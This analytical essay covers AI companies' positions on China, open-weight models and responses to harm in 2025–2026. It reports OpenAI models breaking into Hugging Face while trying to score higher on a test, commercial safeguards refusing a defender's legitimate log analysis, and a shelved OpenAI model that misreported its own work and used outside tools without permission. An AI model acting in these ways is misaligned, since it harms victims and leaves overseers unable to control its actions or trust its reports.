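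Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says the government reviews models before public release. The common claim that China won't accept any slowdown is therefore wrong about regulation in general. It may be more accurate for tests of dangerous abilities, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI focused on content.

### The same rivalry, opposite policies

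Companies that agree about the importance of beating China disagree about how to do it. At an event described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD accepted some export controls but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Nvidia has gone further, calling the controls "misguided" and arguing that America wins by sharing its technology. These positions match the companies' interests fairly well:

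| Who | What they say beating China requires | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip exports | More customers for its chips |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | More data centres, government use of AI and freer use of copyrighted work | Cheaper training and more sales |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer rules for Meta to follow |
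| Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |

These companies ask for different policies, which suggests that their own interests, and not just a shared belief about China, shape much of what they ask for. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the government's shift towards exports similarly, arguing that American technology leaders had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls.

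People in the industry may still believe the arguments that serve their companies' interests. Someone who works for a chipmaker may come to believe that exports are good for America, and someone who fears Chinese AI may choose to work at Anthropic. Some positions are also harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the voluntary testing scheme in May 2026, although it would have applied to their own models. One possible explanation is that large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, but Zuckerberg, who runs a much larger company, lobbied against the scheme.

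The race narrative doesn't seem to be common across the profession either. Hardly any of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named international competition as their main worry. The narrative is much easier to find among executives, investors and lobbyists, whose job includes persuading governments, so if it belongs to a culture, it is probably that of a small group.

In September 2026 the argument about China was used against some of these executives. On September 12 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Musk had reportedly lobbied against the voluntary testing scheme four months earlier. A coordinated slowdown would also hold back a company's competitors, so Musk could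 have supported it and opposed the testing scheme without changing his mind about China.

Trump refused the next day. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Amodei and Altman had both told Washington for years that America had to stay ahead of China, which was the same reason Trump now gave for not slowing down.

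## The 2026 dispute over publishing powerful models

Rivalry with China intensified a dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. In July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model nearly matched the best American ones, dozens of companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic declined to join them. Much of the dispute was about hacking, and both sides said they wanted to protect people from it.

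### GPT-2 and the first argument about withholding a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones in stages. In August two computer scientists from Brown University announced that they had built a copy of the full model. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

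Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless even once everyone had it, so delaying its release probably prevented little harm. Outsiders took only about six months to copy it, which also showed how short a head start can be.

Five years later, the evidence still mostly favoured publishing language models. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* describes a review of that evidence by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues. They found very little to suggest that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did, and thought AI was helping defenders of computer systems more than attackers. But people had already widely used open image generators to make intimate pictures of others without consent. No language model at the time could find thousands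 of serious software flaws, so the review can't settle what companies should have done in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 9 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that they were its own.

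The way Hugging Face investigated the attack mattered most to the dispute over open weights. Its staff wanted an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers. It finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

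In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped the victim. Supporters of open models used the incident to argue their case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

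Hugging Face was more restrained in its own disclosure. It described GLM-5.2 as a tool for reconstructing the attack, not for keeping the attacker out, and said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue also has a commercial reason to praise open models, because his company's business depends on them.

The incident doesn't clearly favour either side. The attacking models were closed, so keeping their weights private did not protect Hugging Face. But OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do much the same. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the safeguards hindered only the defender in this case, because the attacking models' operator had switched off their restrictions while Hugging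 Face was still subject to those on commercial models.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in the same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's success prompted American companies to defend open weights publicly. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised a letter in response, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated July 24 and lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and a16z. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2.

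Most of the letter is about cheaper AI, more competition and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are about as capable. They also think that outsiders who can examine a model will find flaws its developer missed, and that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

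Anthropic replied on July 27 in a post by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of someone else's. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

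Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted each model tested to settle the question.

A rule that treats open and closed models equally could still affect them very differently. A developer whose closed model fails a test can restrict access to it, whereas one that wants to publish weights might have to keep the model private. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's tests could amount to a ban on the most capable ones. That would be reasonable if those models were too dangerous to publish, so whether the rule is reasonable depends largely on where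 the government sets the threshold. Mishcon de Reya supports exempting small developers, as Anthropic proposes, but doesn't want AI labs alone to set the threshold.

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg made the most ambitious case for spreading AI widely. His op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*, which Zuckerberg (2026) titled *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, came out on July 28. A 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on August 10. Both call a balance of power "the foundation of safety". The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

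1. People want different things, so no single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could be good for everyone.
2. Anyone who had the only superintelligence would have power over everybody else.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, as they do in a democracy or a market.
4. If everyone has superintelligence, they can keep each other in check with it.
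5. Society can make sure that those who defend it have more resources than those who attack it.
6. The safest policy is therefore to distribute superintelligence widely, and to be very reluctant to restrict what individuals can do with it.

The first two premises are plausible, and the danger of concentrated power is real. In June, a US government order cut off access to two Anthropic models. Zuckerberg also argues that the most dangerous outcome would be labs building powerful models and keeping them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. Even a well-meaning lab could abuse power that nobody outside it could check.

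Zuckerberg supports the fourth premise with thought experiments. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to strengthen every system.

These examples compare one owner with billions and leave out the options in between, which in 2026 included giving a model to 200 vetted organisations or giving everyone a filtered version. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect because both sides in a lawsuit know they are in a dispute, whereas an attacker can try thousands of targets until it finds one that is unprepared.

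The fifth premise is hard to reconcile with the fourth, because if defenders always have more power, access isn't equal. Zuckerberg says defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. That is probably true of a bank or an army, but a small hospital may have less of both than the gang attacking it. He also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. This would give chosen defenders a head start, much like the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The main difference is that Zuckerberg doesn't want the head start to delay the release, and he warns that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk.

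Zuckerberg's best evidence is that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. But the record is mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Publishing code lets people inspect it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw. AI can now do much of the inspecting, though, which is one of his reasons for optimism.

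Even if all five premises are true and the conclusion follows, that doesn't show that companies should publish weights. Meta could give billions of people a free AI assistant on its own servers and still filter dangerous requests. But Meta would then be one of the few companies holding the power Zuckerberg wants to spread. Meta also plans to publish less than his philosophy would suggest. The essay promises to publish "some" models, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta began with Muse Glimmer and planned to publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

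### Wroe's objection

In an essay for Open Forum, David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, compares the op-ed to the gun-rights slogan about good guys with guns. He argues that nothing guarantees a stable balance between the law-abiding majority and everyone else. During the Cold War, strategists spent whole careers trying to keep nuclear deterrence stable with two main players, and Zuckerberg's plan would have billions. He adds that even if a balance eventually emerged, the world might first go through a period of severe attacks.

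Wroe also thinks the comparison with open-source software is a poor one. Volunteers who inspect a program find accidental flaws, but security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. He disagrees that the only alternative to open distribution is control by a government and one or two labs, since elected governments could regulate access without keeping the technology for themselves.

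He notes that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats, and argues that if the strategy can't cope with the most dangerous use of AI, it can't be very reliable against hacking either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote in the op-ed that broad access could deal with cybersecurity, but that governments and other institutions should coordinate on responsible deployment for threats such as biological ones.

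The exception is weaker in the August essay, where Zuckerberg says labs should keep reducing biological risks in their models while governments control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He notes that biological attacks have been rare and suggests changing the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, which is risky if the first could be a pandemic.

But treating biology separately isn't necessarily inconsistent, because software companies can often release a fix within days and nobody can do that for the human immune system. If that is Zuckerberg's reason, however, safety depends on how easy defence is in each field rather than on a balance of power.

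The comparison with guns also leaves out that a defender with a capable AI model can repair the flaw the attacker was going to use, while a good guy with a gun can only shoot back. This difference is probably the best answer to Wroe, though its strength depends on how quickly the repairs reach people's computers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An AI model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, and a properly repaired flaw is gone for good. AI might therefore favour attackers at first, while old software is still full of flaws, and defenders later.

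By June 2026, the first 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic later offered $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

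The time available for repairs depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be smaller.

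A head start of a few months over attackers can make a big difference. Suppose a company knows of 600 serious flaws in its software and can repair 100 a month (the numbers are invented). With a head start of seven months, it can repair them all. With four months, 200 remain when attackers get an equally good model. If the developer publishes its model straight away, all 600 remain.

However, a head start is useless to a company that can't use the model, because the company never learns about the 600 flaws. This is the strongest argument for wide access, and Anthropic partly accepts it. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them. It started with those whose software many others rely on, where one repair can protect a huge number of users. For most of the partners it added that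 month, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

But users still have to install a repair once it has been made. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that most companies depend heavily on old software and have too few security staff. Such companies may be slow to install repairs that others have made. They would also struggle to make good use of a free open-weight model, because someone has to run it and act on the results, so neither side of the dispute has much to offer them.

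The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Alexander is less alarmed, because most past bioterrorists have killed nobody. He expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them much worse, and thinks governments would ban open weights after the first deaths. He admits that these smaller attacks might not come in time to serve as a warning if attacks are rare and AI improves fast.

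### Who decides who counts as a defender

Restricting a model to vetted defenders also divides people into good and bad. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says selective access lets the labs make money from hacking tools while keeping them in the hands of "the good guys". Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI seems uneasy about deciding who gets access to its models for cyber defense. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI hopes to rely on identity checks and other objective evidence, applied automatically where possible. But it chooses what counts as evidence, so it is still deciding who gets access.

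Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out its criteria in October. Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether its identity can be confirmed, which laws it operates under and whom it works for. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police, so it doesn't simply assume that governments are trustworthy. Applicants must also protect their accounts against theft, so an honest company can still fail through carelessness.

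The US government helps review every new organisation that applies for the highest level. In June, it had already asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from defenders. Delangue made a similar complaint about the labs.

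Vetting can also be too strict or too slow. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted programme only after the attack. In August it introduced two levels of access for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the higher-level model responded to 95% of advanced security requests. The lower-level model responded to 2%, hardly more than the ordinary model's 1.5%. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in five days. A company that applies only once it is attacked will probably get its answer too late, which is why Hugging Face advises others to have a model ready beforehand.

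Publishing a model avoids all this vetting, but supporters of publishing still divide people into good guys and bad guys. Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify "bad actors" and democratic countries to stay ahead of their rivals. The letter's case for open models likewise depends on defenders outmatching attackers. The two sides disagree mainly about who should separate the good from the bad, and when. Under restricted access, a company or government does this before anyone can use the model, whereas with open weights the police do it, usually after someone has done harm.

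Neither approach would have helped much against the attack on Hugging Face, because no malicious person had ordered it and OpenAI would have passed any test for trustworthy defenders.

### How the positions fit the companies' interests

A company's business goes a long way towards predicting its position on open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out:

| Company | What it did in July 2026 | Its commercial interest |
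|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter and launched an alliance to promote open models | More models mean more demand for its chips |
| Microsoft | Organised the letter | It rents out computing power, which companies need to run open models |
| Meta | Signed | It doesn't depend on selling access to its models |
| Hugging Face | Signed | It hosts open models |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed a day or two later | They sell access to closed models, which compete with open ones |
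| Anthropic | Declined to sign | It sells access to closed models too |

Commercial interest is enough to explain the first four positions without appealing to culture. But it can't explain why Google and OpenAI signed while Anthropic, which has a similar business, did not.

One possible reason is that the letter asks the government not to restrict open models but doesn't oblige anyone to publish one, so Google and OpenAI could earn goodwill by signing and still keep their best models private. OpenAI's position was also flexible. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs as warning Washington about powerful open weights, although OpenAI's spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness.

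Anthropic could have gained the same goodwill just as easily by signing, but it refused. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier lab to do so, at a time when it was already in disputes with the Pentagon and the White House. Amodei had set out the same worries in an essay six months earlier, so the evidence of his beliefs predates the decision, and the explanation isn't circular in the way Schein warned about. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that beliefs at the top of a company can affect what it does. It isn't conclusive, because tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and signing would have meant endorsing claims that Amodei had publicly disputed.

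Meta's changes of direction, however, can't easily be explained by its founder or its national culture, because both stayed the same while the company reversed its position twice in two years. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", and explained that publishing models didn't undercut Meta's revenue. A year later he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In August 2026 Meta began publishing models again. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind about the risks, but Meta's commercial position was changing too. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that it had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

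In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton argues that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's interests. Legal protection for distillation, for instance, would let Meta learn from its rivals' models. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. An argument can be sound even if it benefits the person making it, and some people with nothing to gain from Meta's success agree with part of Zuckerberg's. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg out of touch but agreed with him that open-source AI is important.

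American culture can't explain the dispute, because most of the companies on both sides are American. The French company Mistral was also among the letter's first signatories. The culture of open-source software is a more plausible influence. The letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, and engineers who grew up with that tradition may well see publishing as the natural way to fix insecure software. But four of the first signatories (Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) had been launch partners in Anthropic's restricted programme in April, so they evidently didn't feel they had to choose between publishing models and restricting access to them.

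A company's public position may also differ from what its staff think. On July 28, the day of Zuckerberg's op-ed, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, also signed. The statement's central request doesn't mention open weights, so Song may agree with Zuckerberg about publishing models. But Song wants the means to slow down, while Zuckerberg thinks even a month's delay could be dangerous.

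## How companies responded when their own models did harm

The good-guys-bad-guys framing, in which harm is the work of bad people, is testable. If it affects what companies do, they should respond with faster and stronger safeguards to harms with an obvious villain, such as hacking, than to harms from ordinary use or from the model's own behaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous answers to a lonely teenager.

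Hacking seems to fit the pattern, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all put some limit on their models' hacking abilities before release. But hacking can also do damage on a huge scale, which would justify early safeguards regardless of how developers think about villains, so other harms make a better test. The best-documented cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they can show that the pattern has exceptions but not how common those exceptions are. They also leave out problems that companies quietly fixed before anyone noticed.

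### Grok and the users X threatened

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothing. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and runs X. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok publicly shared around 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 9, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. That is about 250,000 images a day, though the figures need some caution because the OECD's summary is AI-generated.

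xAI can hardly have missed the images, because they appeared on its own site. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that Musk generated a picture of himself in a bikini on January 1. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that the images of children also apparently broke xAI's own policy. On January 2 the French government called some of the content "clearly illegal". A reply that Grok generated for users the same day mentioned finding "lapses in safeguards", but this was a chatbot's answer to a question rather than a statement from xAI, whose representatives did not respond to journalists.

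In its first official statement, on January 3, X's safety team said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". It threatened to suspend their accounts and cooperate with the authorities. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. X's new terms of service, which took effect on January 15, also made users responsible for AI content they created.

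X later changed the product, limiting Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on January 9. However, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app without subscribing. Paying users are easier to identify, so the limit still fit a policy of catching users who misused the tools. On January 14, more than two weeks after the flood of images began, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the block also applied to paying users.

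The people who asked for these images were obvious culprits, so the framing should have led to quick safeguards. Instead, it may have delayed safeguards, because X could treat threatening users as a sufficient remedy. The framing may predict who a company will act against first rather than how fast it will act. But this prediction was made after seeing the result, and it would need testing on other cases.

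X clearly displaced responsibility, at least in its public statements, when it blamed only the users who requested the images. Its own software made and published them. After the first few days, at the latest, the company could foresee that more would follow, and its later block suggests that it could have prevented many of them. The users also deserve blame, and the threat of prosecution may have deterred some of them.

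### OpenAI's answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot told him his suicidal thoughts were valid and later gave him instructions for acting on them.

In November, OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*). According to PC Gamer, the company's filing attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

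Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists the company's reasons. OpenAI said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Its terms of service restricted use by people under 18, banned content about suicide or self-harm, and warned customers that they used ChatGPT "at your sole risk". The company also said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

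Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame onto the teenager, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports. He blamed how the company had programmed ChatGPT.

Some of OpenAI's points are relevant. If Raine was already suicidal, it is hard to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But the claim that his use was "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the rule against discussing suicide, since the company must have thought of such use to ban it. The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working and also that the software repeatedly detected a person in danger while the conversations continued.

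The filing is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes. Lawyers usually include every defence they can, because a defendant who leaves one out of its answer may lose the right to use it later. They also have a reason to blame the user, since a jury that finds the user partly at fault may award less money. The long list of types of misuse reads like standard drafting for a lawsuit over a faulty product.

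In Raine's case, OpenAI blamed the user even though Section 230 may not shield the company from liability for what its own chatbot writes. But product liability law lets a company argue that the user misused its product, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have blamed him without a legal reason to.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) are slightly better evidence, because they apply to everyone rather than to one opponent in court. They say "We hold people accountable for appropriate use of our services", but also that the company builds "with safety first". Both quotations are from the version that took effect in October 2025, after the family had sued, so lawyers may have influenced the wording here too.

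OpenAI denied responsibility in court but still changed ChatGPT to make such harm less likely. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the lawsuit and two months before it filed that denial. The change came five months after Raine's death, and only after his parents had made the case public.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed a document setting out what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's own staff had written it, so the company could not blame a user. According to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the Reuters report as carried by Dawn, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

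Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules, according to Reuters reporting cited in a letter to Meta that Senator Markey's office published. Meta said the passage about children was an error, but it did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public.

These rules are unusually good evidence because employees wrote them for internal use, before any scandal, and weren't trying to persuade a court or a senator. Somebody had imagined a child flirting with a chatbot and written down that it was acceptable, so this wasn't an oversight by engineers who had never considered children. The ethics specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed complained that product teams ignored them, but here the chief ethicist reportedly approved the rules. We can't tell from the document why. The reviewers may have worried more about making the chatbots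 dull, or each department may have assumed that another had checked the passage properly.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and one that produces the material itself. The distinction also applies to Grok. Social media companies spent decades dealing with troubling posts written by users. Managers at Meta and X who learned their trade there may have carried over to chatbots the assumption that the user is the author, much as Schein would expect. This cultural explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

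Within weeks of the rules becoming public, Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. The characters it restricted included one called "Step Mom". The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and described the new measures as interim.

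The harm came from ordinary use and involved no bad actor, yet Meta admitted a mistake and changed its product about as fast as X did. This again counts against the prediction.

### What the safety frameworks track

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks, as California's frontier AI law defines them, and "systemic" risks under the European Union's AI Act.

California's definition requires a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. It includes help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that contributed to the deaths of 1,000 teenagers in separate incidents would not meet this definition, and neither would 3 million sexualised images. The European definition is broader because it includes public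 health and fundamental rights, but it too concerns large-scale effects.

Whether the frameworks cover a harm depends more on its scale and suddenness than on whether a malicious person causes it. The frameworks concentrate on weapons and hacking and leave out most harms from ordinary use, which appears to support the critics. But the law also covers loss of control, which involves no malicious person either.

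California's law does not fully explain what is missing, because OpenAI's earlier framework, from April 2025, was already tracking biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself five months before the law passed. The legislators may have copied the industry's priorities, or both may have listened to the same experts. Those priorities are reasonable in one respect, since a company can correct a chatbot's bad advice after the first complaints but can't recall a virus once it has been released.

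Usage policies prohibit many of the harms that the frameworks leave out, and companies test for some of these before release. But while a framework sets out when the company must hold back, a usage policy mostly restricts what customers can do, and under OpenAI's policy a customer who breaks the rules may lose access. When a usage policy covers a harm, the company has stated in writing, before anyone is hurt, that the user is responsible.

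### The model OpenAI didn't release

In 2026, OpenAI took its strongest precautions against harm no user had asked for. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July while trying to score higher on a test. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

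In August OpenAI announced that the pause had lasted two weeks, and described new monitoring. Automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the training run or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). A model can do a lot in an hour, but the rule holds the company to a deadline and doesn't depend on finding a culprit.

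Meta had a similar incident that summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another organisation's system, and that Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. That may be true, but Widder and Nafus found that long supply chains make this kind of explanation possible.

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks alone, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite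 meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the clearest case against the critics' claim. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of how the product behaved, and it didn't blame users or foreigners. The harm hadn't happened yet, so the company can't have been reacting to complaints about this model.

Money could still explain part of the decision. An assistant that lies about its work is a poor product, and a business customer might sue if the assistant used an outside service without permission. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier so that it could serve existing ones. That gave it less reason to rush out another model that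 would attract customers. But OpenAI held Astra back when it could have released it with a warning, as companies have often done with flawed software.

### Two resignations

The pauses did not satisfy everyone inside the companies. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his announcement: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon wrote that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

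In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His answer was not defensive, which is unusual for a senior employee. It is also evidence that people can accept the charge of irresponsibility and carry on with the work, which makes attitudes a poor guide to conduct.

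In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He blamed a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse. His stated reason for the call was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, although the timing suggests a reply to Coxon. He had signed the staff statement on pacing AI research in July, so he was probably already moving in this direction.

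Coxon had worked at both companies and judged them alike. If his complaint is right, the cause is likely to be something they share, such as competition or the profession's outlook, rather than the culture of either company.

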